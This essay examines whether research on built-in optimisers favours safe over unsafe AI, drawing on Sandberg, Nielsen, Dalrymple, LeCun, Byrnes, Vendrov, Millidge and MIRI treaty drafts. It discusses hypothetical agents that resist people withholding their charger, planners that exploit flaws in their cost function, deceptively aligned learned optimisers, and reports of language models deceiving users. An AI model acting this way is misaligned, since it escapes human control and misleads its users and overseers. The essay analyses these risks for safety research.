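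People have a poor record of predicting the effects of new technologies, and Sandberg gives two examples. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

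According to Sandberg, a technology's risks are easier to predict when they follow from one of its defining features. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. Prediction is also easier if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. It is harder for general-purpose technologies and for those whose benefits are indirect.

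Built-in optimisers have two weaknesses as a technology to speed up for the sake of safety. First, a convex solver is about as general-purpose as a technique can be. Second, the safety benefit is less direct than the gain in capability, which only requires that the network perform better. For the solver to make AI safer, developers have to use it in place of something worse, the network must not learn another optimiser, and someone has to read the objective, recognise a mistake in it and be willing to act.

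Timing looks easier to affect. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg thinks they are bad examples because each used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. He prefers the example of solar power, where the price of modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly 11% of its starting level. Early support for an uncompetitive product can therefore help make it competitive. Research also often yields most in its early stages, so extra money makes the most difference in small, neglected fields. Sandberg adds that it helps to have an existing technical core to improve on, and that being unglamorous is often a good sign. Differentiable solver layers fit this description fairly well because they adapt existing solvers, but game-playing tree search doesn't,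 because it had a large laboratory behind it.

Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. After three of the first commercial jet airliners, de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do poorly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people, as it would be if a learned objective looked right in every test but went wrong years later. Companies will pay for a built-in optimiser that makes a product better, but they have less reason to pay for research on reading its objective. That research would make the system easier to check, and it might need outside support.

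Sandberg describes the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one party can affect everyone by acting alone. Suppose ten groups are considering a harmful line of research, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the research is beneficial, the same arrangement helps, because only one group has to recognise its value. So a group that isn't sure whether the research is harmful or beneficial should worry if it is the only one that wants to proceed, and should at least discuss its reasoning with the groups that decided against it.

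### Who says which technologies are defensive?

Nielsen's main objection is that well-informed people put the same technology in opposite classes, and each side thinks its answer is obvious. One of his examples is Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles. The shield seems plainly defensive, but many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more able and more likely to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might respond rashly to the shield.

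Another of his examples is the brain-computer interface. Some people tell him it is obviously defensive, since it may amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent systems. Others point out that it may let companies or governments influence or even dominate individuals.

These disagreements are mostly about what people would do with the devices, not how the devices work. People can agree on every technical detail of a missile shield and still disagree about what a government would do once it had one. Similarly, researchers might agree that a certain design for a built-in optimiser makes the objective readable, but disagree about whether developers will read it or take the readability as a reason to deploy sooner, which better engineering would not resolve.

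John von Neumann made a stronger objection in 1955, arguing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes him as saying that military secrecy succeeds for perhaps five years, and that a division into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. This seems right, and by the same reasoning, research on built-in optimisers could be worthwhile without giving safe AI a permanent advantage, if it helps during the years when the danger is greatest.

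Nielsen doesn't abandon the idea either. He thinks we can often tell fairly well whether an existing technology reduces risk, as flame-retardant building materials do, but that the long-run effects of a new one are much harder to judge. He advises regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work still counts as risk-reducing, using independent assessments from diverse sources, and studying which past technologies had surprising consequences. A favourable assessment of small solver layers in 2017 would therefore be weak evidence about putting similar layers into large language models.

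Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, has a rival formulation called *defensive acceleration* (def/acc or d/acc). Nielsen recommends Buterin's essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), and the forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* treats def/acc and differential technological development as similar theories. The name emphasises only building defences faster, whereas Bostrom also wanted to delay dangerous technologies. Researchers will probably accept def/acc more readily, since, as Sandberg says, they resist cuts to their field and welcome new money. But it relies more on the word "defensive", which Nielsen's examples call into question. Built-in optimisers would also be hard to count as defensive, because they protect only the people who use them. They would certainly fail a stricter standard raised in *Beyond Defensive Technology*, which is to work only when someone is using them for defence,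 because a solver minimises whatever objective it is given.

### A test for research that advances both sides

Suppose that safe methods, meaning methods good enough to specify and check the goals of very capable systems, are due $S$ years from now. Dangerous capability, meaning AI that could do catastrophic damage if its goals were wrong, is due in $D$ years. A piece of research brings safe methods forward by $s$ years and dangerous capability forward by $d$ years. The period of danger without safe methods was $S - D$, and it becomes

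$$(S - s) - (D - d) = (S - D) - (s - d).$$

The gap shrinks whenever $s$ is greater than $d$. This condition is weaker than it sounds, but it is the natural reading of the claim that some research speeds up safe AI more than unsafe AI. Dalrymple's cautious claim about built-in optimisers seems to be of this kind.

These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. Suppose safe methods would arrive in 10 years and dangerous capability in 8, and that research on built-in optimisers would shorten these times to 8.5 and 7 years. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

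| | Safe methods | Dangerous capability | Years of danger without safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 |
| Research that advances both | Year 8.5 | Year 7 | 1.5 |
| Research that advances only safety | Year 8.5 | Year 8 | 0.5 |
| Research that also draws developers away from unsafe designs | Year 8.5 | Year 9 | None, with half a year to spare |

The research that advances both sides shrinks the gap from 2 years to 1.5, so it passes the weak test, but dangerous capability still arrives before safe methods. To reverse the order, $s - d$ would have to exceed 2. For example, research that brought dangerous capability forward by one year would have to bring safe methods forward by more than three.

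The research also leaves one year less to put in place any safeguard it does not speed up before dangerous capability arrives. For example, an AI inspection law that takes effect in 7.5 years regardless of the research would come half a year after dangerous capability instead of half a year before.

The last row of the table covers the hoped-for case, in which developers use built-in optimisers as a substitute for designs that would have become dangerous. Then $d$ can be negative, and a modest gain for safety is enough to reverse the order. The row above it covers a different project the researchers could have chosen, one that helped safety just as much and did nothing for capability. That project would leave only half a year of danger.

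A smaller gap does not necessarily reduce the total risk. Suppose each year of danger without safe methods carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The risk is then $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ over two years and $1 - 0.9^{1.5}$, or about 15%, over a year and a half. On these assumptions the research helps, although the danger still arrives before the safe methods, and sooner than it would have without the research. But other safeguards have had a year less to develop, which may raise the annual risk. If it rises above about 13%, the research does more harm than good.

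If any catastrophe would come immediately with the first dangerous system, cutting the delay in safe methods from two years to a year and a half would make no difference. Research would help only if it reversed the order, so that safe methods arrived before the dangerous system. Anyone who claims that research on built-in optimisers favours safety should therefore say whether they expect it to narrow the gap, reverse the order or lower the total risk, and what they assume about safeguards whose timing the research doesn't change.

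### What models of speed and learning add

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also distinguishes *state risks*, such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them, from *step risks*, which come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system. McAleese treats AI as a step risk, and supposes that a superintelligence with the right goals could then remove most of the other risks. Delay therefore gives people more time to make the step safe but prolongs their exposure to those other risks, a drawback that McAleese adds to Bostrom's 2002 argument.

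McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year reduces total risk if other sources add less than one percentage point of risk during that year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 of a percentage point a year, so whether delay helps depends on other human-made risks.

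The same rule gives a rough test for research on built-in optimisers. If the research brings superintelligence forward by a year, it adds about one percentage point of risk through lost alignment work, minus whatever other risk the world avoids in that year. To be worth doing, the research would have to make the transition to superintelligence safer by more than this. McAleese stresses that his numbers are very uncertain, and the comparison is more useful than the figures.

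Economists have found further reasons why faster progress could either raise or lower risk. Clancy describes models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Under fairly standard assumptions, a society gives up some growth for a better chance of survival as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, other things being equal. Yet faster growth can reduce the total risk, because society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner and is in danger for fewer years.

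This argument supports speeding up growth in general, and it applies to built-in optimisers only if developers spend more on safety as their systems improve. Clancy's own calculations, which cover engineered pandemics but not risks from AI, also show how much such conclusions depend on the forecasts. He estimates that subject experts put the annual risk of extinction about 140 times higher than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. In one version of his model, the experts' figures make accelerating science a bad choice if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. With the forecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more.

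Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning to the problem. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky because the model doesn't allow scaling back down, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. A firm decides how fast to scale, and its interests differ from society's. For example, it might receive all the gains but bear only a fifth of the harm. A step with equal chances of +10 and −10 is then worth zero on average to society but $\tfrac12 \times 10 - \tfrac12 \times 2 = 4$ to the firm.

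Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best worst-case guarantee. At each date the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it revises the cap as news comes in. The firm may do as it likes below the cap. Whatever the firm knows privately, and however strongly its interests are skewed in this direction, society's expected outcome is at least as good as if the regulator had made every choice. Where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it remain open questions.

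In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become harmless as people find ways to mitigate it, but at larger scale this happens no faster and possibly more slowly. If the yearly chance of finding a fix falls from 20% to 10%, the expected wait doubles from 5 years to 10. In the example above, the date of safe methods may then depend on the date of dangerous capability. Research that leads firms to scale up sooner could delay the safe methods it was meant to bring forward, making $s$ smaller than the researchers expect.

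A speed limit would also change the value of research that advances both sides. If a cap on scale held dangerous capability at year 8, research on built-in optimisers could bring safe methods forward to year 8.5 without the lost year, leaving a gap of half a year. Such a cap might be more practical than restricting the research itself. By Sandberg's criteria, the large data centres that train the biggest models are a better target for control than solver code because they are expensive and hard to hide.

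## The case for pursuing the research

Dalrymple's note contains the main argument that research on built-in optimisers would help safe AI more than unsafe AI. He wrote it as a few informal paragraphs, but it separates into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks do better on some tasks if they can optimise at inference, that is, while they are running and not just during training.
2. Training rewards performance, so as general-purpose networks grow, it will tend to produce learned optimisers.
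3. Engineers can understand and control an optimiser better if they wrote it themselves.
4. If a built-in optimiser costs no performance, it removes the incentive for training to produce a learned one.
5. Research on built-in optimisers therefore speeds up safe AI more than unsafe AI, though it speeds up both.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empirical | Do built-in optimisers perform well enough to be adopted? |
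| 2 | Empirical prediction, partly inferred from 1 | Does a built-in optimiser stop a network from learning its own? |
| 3 | Empirical | Are built-in optimisers easier to control? |
| 4 | Empirical, with a condition about performance | The condition: Do built-in optimisers perform well enough to be adopted? The effect: Does a built-in optimiser stop a network from learning its own? |
| 5 | Conclusion, which also depends on who uses the results | Who gains when the research is published? |

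Dalrymple took the first two premises from Hubinger and colleagues: a network that can search may cope with a maze it has never seen, and one search routine may take up less room in the weights than a long list of memorised responses. He proposed checking the first premise by looking at whether researchers who want better performance build optimisers into their networks on purpose, as they should if optimising at inference helps. In 2019 some people said they saw little sign of this, and took its absence as evidence against learned optimisers. By early 2022 Dalrymple could list examples from language processing, robotics and energy systems.

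Successful built-in solvers like these are some evidence that engineers can build in optimisation without losing performance. They are also some evidence for the fear behind this remedy, that a large general-purpose network would benefit from learning to optimise by itself.

The fourth premise is stricter than it looks. Suppose a network's error is 10 with no optimiser, 5 if it learns one, and 6 if engineers build one in. If the network with the built-in optimiser could still reach 5 by learning another, then learning one would lower the error by 1 point instead of 5, but training would still favour it.

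The conclusion also depends on developers using the control that a built-in optimiser gives them, and the premises don't guarantee that they will. A developer who installs a solver only to improve the product gets the benefit described in the first premise but not the one described in the third.

Dalrymple claimed only a weak effect, but part of the attraction was that he knew of so few ideas for dealing with deceptive alignment. He listed five:

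- making systems care only about immediate results, which would probably make them less competitive
- penalising complexity in the network, which by rough consensus would not work
- inspecting the trained network
- adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a system misbehave and trains on them
- hard-coding the optimisation, which he called "transparency via architecture".

He did not expect hard-coding to be enough by itself. He hoped to combine it with a method for eliciting latent knowledge (getting a network to report truthfully what it has learned about the world) and perhaps one or two ideas that nobody had had yet. So it would be a mistake to reject the research merely because built-in optimisers can't rule out deception by themselves, though hard-coding will be of little use unless researchers also develop the other methods.

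### Why a written search exposes the objective

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", explained the third premise in a 2019 forum comment. Another commenter had asked why it matters whether training produces the search algorithm, if it produces the objective in either case. Mikulik replied that hard-coding the search gives the programmer more access to the objective and more control over it. He suggested that it would be hard to tell which weights of an enormous recurrent network represent a learned optimiser's objective. If the optimiser were hard-coded, programmers could train the objective directly towards a goal they want, or force it to take a certain form.

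In the maze with red doors, suppose a built-in path-finder heads for the square with the highest score, and that the score is

$$r = a \cdot \text{door} + b \cdot \text{red},$$

where "door" and "red" are each 1 or 0 and training sets $a$ and $b$. Doors should score 1 and other squares 0. Every door in training is red and nothing else is, so any pair with $a + b = 1$ fits perfectly, including $a = 0$, $b = 1$, which is the agent that seeks red things. Engineers can train the objective directly by giving the network one blue door labelled 1, which forces $a = 1$ and so $b = 0$. Or they can constrain its form by deleting the second term.

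They could also add blue doors to the training mazes of a learned optimiser, but they would see only that it now walks to blue doors. It might do that for some other reason, including the deceptive one. With the built-in path-finder, they can read $a$ and $b$.

Mikulik made two qualifications. First, the benefit depends on the parts of the system learning what they are meant to, with no additional optimiser appearing among them. Second, the learned objective may still be very wrong in situations unlike the training data. The engineers in the maze example were lucky to have thought of colour. If every door in training also had a brass handle, and the score depended on a learned mixture of a thousand unnamed features, they might not know which blue door to show the system.

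Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing what the learned part is allowed to represent. Dalrymple's reading list includes an example, a controller for heating and cooling buildings that Chen, Cai and Bergés published in 2019. It has a built-in planner whose unknowns describe how the building and its equipment behave. Training on expert demonstrations sets those unknowns, so the learned numbers have a physical meaning. This works well for a building because engineers already know roughly what equations govern it. The equivalent for an assistant that has to deal with people is much less clear.

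### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build whole intelligent agents around a built-in optimiser. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and calls the approach objective-driven AI. In his slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), he describes the aim as systems that can learn, remember, reason and plan, "yet are steerable and safe".

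The agent has a learned *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. To decide what to do, it considers a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, uses the model to predict the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow, and adjusts the actions to make the total predicted cost as low as possible:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \; \sum_{k=1}^{T} \big[\, IC(s_k) + TC(s_k) \,\big].$$

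This resembles the descent in an energy-based model, with actions in place of the answer $y$. $TC$ is the *trainable critic*, a network that learns to estimate costs further ahead. $IC$ is the *intrinsic cost*, which designers write and training never changes. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and writes that it must be immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Byrnes (2023) quotes his paper at length in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

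In talks, LeCun describes some of the fixed terms as guardrails, which penalise harmful outcomes whatever task the agent has. This proposal is stronger than Dalrymple's because designers would fix part of the objective as well as the search. If it worked, safety would not depend on training having instilled the right goals or on users giving harmless instructions.

A guardrail in the form of a cost can be outweighed, unlike the hard limit in a solver layer. Suppose a quick plan has a task cost of 1 and a predicted harm of 0.2, while a slower plan has a task cost of 3 and no predicted harm. If the designers multiply harm by 5, the quick plan's total cost is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$, against 3 for the slower plan, so the agent chooses the quick one. The agent prefers the slower plan only if the multiplier is above 10. In LeCun's paper, another module, the configurator, can also adjust the intrinsic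 cost to suit the situation. Designers would presumably have to exempt the guardrails from this, or the agent could weaken them.

LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build systems of this kind. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave in Paris while still at Meta. In it, he called for systems that learn world models and plan actions, possibly hierarchically, "so as to fulfill an objective". His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*). *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as its executive chairman.

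He also argues that planning would make AI safer than current systems. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. That seems right but incomplete. An agent cannot avoid a harm it doesn't foresee, but one that predicts consequences well will also be better at causing harm if its cost function favours it.

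AMI Labs says in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that it is developing world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. This may well be a good way to predict the world, but it makes the guardrails harder to write, because a designer who wants to penalise injury to people has to find out how the learned representation encodes an injured person. MuZero's hidden states present a similar problem.

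### Byrnes's objection: nobody knows what cost to write

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on designing such cost functions, argues that LeCun's proposal leaves the hardest part unspecified. LeCun's paper offers a few suggestions for the intrinsic cost, but Byrnes thinks following them would produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

Some of the suggestions concern the agent's own state, such as avoiding hunger (a low battery) and satisfying curiosity. An agent that minimises the chance of a low battery has a reason to stop people from withholding the charger. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, in which the same means, including power, resources and staying switched on, tend to be useful for very different goals. Designers could drop the battery term, but Byrnes thinks that curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing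 a better solar cell raise the same problem.

LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. He doesn't explain how to compute this, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers would combine the ratings, train a network to predict the combined score, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

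An agent could then earn an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. Byrnes does not predict this particular outcome, but he argues that two learned components have to produce sensible scores far outside their training data. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because searching for the highest scores tends to turn up cases where the scores are wrong. An agent that scores well by watching films of happy people might learn to edit them, and discover that some odd texture makes the frozen network respond more strongly than any real person could.

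Built-in optimisers generally risk choosing plans that their critic badly overrates. This problem gets worse as the search improves, since a weak planner may never come across such a plan.

Some commenters tried to repair the design. One pointed out that the intrinsic cost module would receive the world model's internal states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network to generalise, but it would also make the states harder for people to label. The world model would also keep learning after the designers froze the cost. If one number in the state originally stood for "a person is nearby", and further learning moved that information elsewhere, the frozen network would respond to something else. Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning so that human understanding could keep pace, perhaps with little change over any five-year period. That might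 work, but a competitor would be unlikely to wait.

A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture. To address plans that exploit the critic, it recommends that agents reason from scientific theories more than from intuitive guesses, and that people and AI systems keep bringing their theories into agreement. It says these measures respond to the problem without solving it, and that the problem is unsolved even in humans.

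LeCun's general answer is that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, by testing and improving it. The first point is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the agent with the battery isn't trying to dominate anyone. The second is more serious, but Byrnes replies that engineers can't easily fix this fault even with a small example of it running on their computers, because making networks robust to inputs chosen to fool them is an unsolved problem.

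Byrnes is not hostile to the architecture, however. In the comments he says it matters that engineers know which data structure is the world model and which is the critic, even if each is "a big mess" of unreadable numbers, because they can then intervene on each one separately. He also thinks that a hidden planner is unlikely to develop inside the world model of such a system, and that designers could guard against one. So he largely grants the third and fourth premises for this kind of agent. The disaster he expects comes from the built-in planner working as designed. (One commenter was less sure, and suspected that the critic and the module that proposes actions would each learn some modelling and planning of their own.)

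Byrnes also objects to the order of the work. If researchers perfect the planner and the world model first, they may publish a way to build capable agents that don't care about people before anyone knows how to build ones that do. That would bring dangerous capability forward without making safe methods arrive any sooner. He would halt the rest of the programme until someone had solved the cost function. His argument therefore supports research on what to put into a built-in optimiser, but counts against research on making the optimiser stronger.

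### What Dalrymple has proposed since

Dalrymple's next plan, the Open Agency Architecture, was meant to supply the missing objective. People would write a world model they understood and formally specify which outcomes to rule out. A powerful but untrusted search algorithm would then look for a way of acting, and a separate program would check it against the specification before anyone used it. Dalrymple pointed to MuZero as a precedent for separating the model from the planner, though he noted that nothing in MuZero's training makes its model interpretable.

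He also favoured algorithms in which learning affects only the speed of the search. *Branch and bound*, for example, discards a group of options only after proving that none of them can beat the best one found so far. A learned rule can decide which group to examine first. A bad rule makes the search take longer, but once the search finishes, the answer is still the best one according to the written objective. In AlphaZero, by contrast, a bad learned evaluation can lead to a bad move. Limiting learning to the speed of the search is a considerably better version of "transparency via architecture", because nobody has to trust the learned part. The difficulty is then in getting the specification and the world model right, which Dalrymple hoped to make manageable by specifying only limits on the worst harms instead of everything people value. The plan developed into his Safeguarded AI programme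 at ARIA.

By 2026 Dalrymple saw the danger differently. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026), he says that AlphaZero had once convinced him that a system could become strategically capable without becoming moral. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning almost all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. He also believes that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good. Gabriel Alfour disagrees, and says that models regularly try to deceive him without any good reason. Dalrymple concedes that they often deceive users. He says his own confidence came back largely through talking to models, and admits that this should make some people suspicious. Those conversations are weak evidence for a claim as large as his that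 models understand goodness.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a conversation with Vals, he calls AlphaZero a compelling example of a "cold, non-reflective, amoral optimizer" and says optimising for single measures of the state of the world is essentially the root of all evil. He would rather tell a language model in ordinary words how to behave than write a reward specification. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still finds unacceptable. He started his own alignment initiative in April 2026, according to Your Undivided Attention's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself — And to Us?*.

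None of this contradicts the first four premises, which are about how networks work, but it makes the conclusion harder to draw. In 2022 the concern was that a general-purpose network might have learned an optimiser nobody could read, and a built-in planner was considered safer. Dalrymple now thinks a general-purpose network trained on human writing may be safer, and that a planner trained from scratch to minimise one number is closer to what he fears.

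## The cases for avoiding it and for only watching it

Dalrymple's later worry about planners that minimise a single number resembles a suggestion Ivan Vendrov made in August 2022. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov mainly argues that search takes too much computation for training to favour it. He ends by speculating that people may be wrong to find explicit search reassuring for safety.

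### Search can find the mistakes in its objective

Vendrov compares an agent trained end to end by gradient descent with an AI tool that writes ordinary code for whatever problem a user describes. He thinks the agent may be safer. The tool's code would resemble human code, and human programmers prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. The shortest program for a hard problem is usually a search with a simple objective, and he expects such objectives to be brittle.

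A short program can also be hard to predict. One of his examples is the $3n+1$ rule, which halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. Applied repeatedly, the rule takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. This matters for the premise that engineers can better understand an optimiser they wrote themselves, because they may understand every line of it and still not know what it will return.

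The risk of finding an overrated plan can grow quickly with the amount of search. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is disastrous, but the objective mistakenly gives it the highest score. A search that looks at 10 random plans has a 1% chance of coming across such a plan. With 800 plans the chance is 55%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A real search favours high-scoring plans instead of sampling at random, so it would probably find one sooner. A network that repeats the kind of plan that worked in training might never come across one.

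Vendrov acknowledges in a footnote that very capable systems could be lethal with or without search. He says only that search seems to him more likely to fail catastrophically at a given level of capability, and he offers no experiment to support this.

Vendrov's argument also counts against tree search and LeCun's planning agents, but hardly against Mesa layers. He treats search as a matter of degree, depending on how many candidates a program evaluates. AlphaZero is a clear case, since he says it considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves. He wouldn't call a network very "search-like" if it took five steps of gradient descent before answering, and he finds it strange to call a method a search if it computes the best solution directly. The Mesa layer comes close to doing that, because it solves a system of linear equations.

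Removing the search from a finished system may not remove the problem, either. AlphaZero's network can choose moves without its tree search, but it learned to do so by imitating the search's results. Vendrov suspects that the network alone might fail in similar ways.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge developed a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote as part of his work at the AI safety company Conjecture. A *direct* optimiser works out an answer to each new problem as it arises, as a tree search does for every move. An *amortised* optimiser learns, from many solved problems, a function that goes straight from a problem to an answer. The learning is expensive and each later answer is cheap, so the cost is spread over all the uses. A commenter on the post suggested a simple way to write this, which is roughly

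$$\text{direct: } \hat y(x) = \arg\min_y L(x,y), \qquad \text{amortised: } \hat y(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \quad \hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(y, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ an answer, $L$ the objective, $D$ the set of solved examples, and $\ell$ the penalty for differing from an example's answer.

To find the square root of $x$, a direct optimiser can look for the positive $y$ that minimises $(y^2 - x)^2$. An amortised optimiser might instead fit a straight line to three examples, the roots of 1, 4 and 9. The line gives 1.84 for the root of 4, which is close, but about 25 for the root of 100, where the direct optimiser finds 10. But if the programmer had typed $y^3$ instead of $y^2$ by mistake, the direct optimiser would return 4.64 for 100, and more computing power would only give that wrong answer to more decimal places.

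Millidge similarly argues that, with enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways that differ arbitrarily from its past behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised optimiser depends on how well it generalises from its examples, and developers can choose the examples as well as the objective. He expects amortised optimisers to be less prone to sudden jumps in capability and probably much safer overall. He also thinks they might absorb a fuzzy idea of human values in a way that direct optimisers cannot.

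Some commenters thought this was too generous to amortised systems. One argued that learning a distribution of solutions doesn't make a system benign, and that Millidge was treating how present networks generalise as a feature of all such systems. Another pointed out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own examples. With enough computation, those examples will include the harmful solutions that a direct optimiser would have found, and the network will learn them.

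Language models allow a fairly clean comparison of direct and amortised optimisation. Developers can train a reward model (a network that scores answers), then either generate many answers each time and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation, or train the language model to produce answers that score highly, which is amortised. According to a commenter, research has found that *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising but the answers get worse, follows different curves in the two cases, which supports the distinction. But the research covered familiar inputs, and Vendrov's claim is about unfamiliar ones.

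Most of the capable systems that use direct optimisation, such as AlphaZero, combine it with amortised optimisation. Millidge expects advanced AI to be mostly amortised with some direct optimisation, which is how he thinks humans work. Developers can also write a search loop around a finished language model without changing its architecture. Abandoning research on built-in optimisers would therefore not keep direct optimisation out of AI systems.

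The argument from brittleness also assumes that a network without a built-in search wouldn't search at all. If training would produce a search anyway, both searches would be brittle, but engineers would at least know where the objective is in the one they wrote. So this part of the case for avoidance depends on Vendrov's main claim, that training rarely favours search.

### Less time for safety work

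The rest of the case for avoidance applies to all research that makes AI more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$.

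The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without having to report the run. Sudden advances worry them more, because there may be little warning. By the same estimate, the transformer architecture alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

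This gives a rough way to estimate $d$, the time by which research brings dangerous capability forward. If a built-in optimiser cut the operations needed by a factor of 1.5, $d$ would be $\ln 1.5 / \ln 3 \approx 0.37$ years, or between four and five months. People who want to avoid the research would say it is worth doing only if it brings safe methods forward by more than that.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

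- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or for evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored) or banned. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says other research would stay legal, including narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

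Neither document mentions built-in optimisers, but the wording suggests how the draft would treat them. A solver layer that controls a building's heating would be legal, and research on reading the objective of an existing built-in optimiser apparently would be too. The status of a Mesa layer for large language models is less clear, since a saving of a few months may not count as dramatic. The draft's notes say that a ban would have to cover algorithms used at inference as well as in training, so it could also apply to a tree search added to a general-purpose model.

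*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or efficiency. Its list of such methods includes "AI architectures, optimizers". "Optimizers" probably refers to training procedures such as gradient descent, but a Mesa layer changes the architecture, so even a small gain from one would seem to be restricted. The list leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting. A tree search added to a finished network might therefore fall outside that clause, although it is much closer to what worries Vendrov.

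Restrictions of this kind would be hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Full-scale tests take far more hardware and are easier to detect. He guesses that most researchers would obey a ban, cutting total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

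None of these writers makes a full case for avoiding built-in optimisers specifically. Vendrov makes his point in a few sentences at the end of a post about something else, and the treaty drafts cover AI research in general. Byrnes comes closest, but he objects to the order in which the work is done, not to built-in planners themselves.

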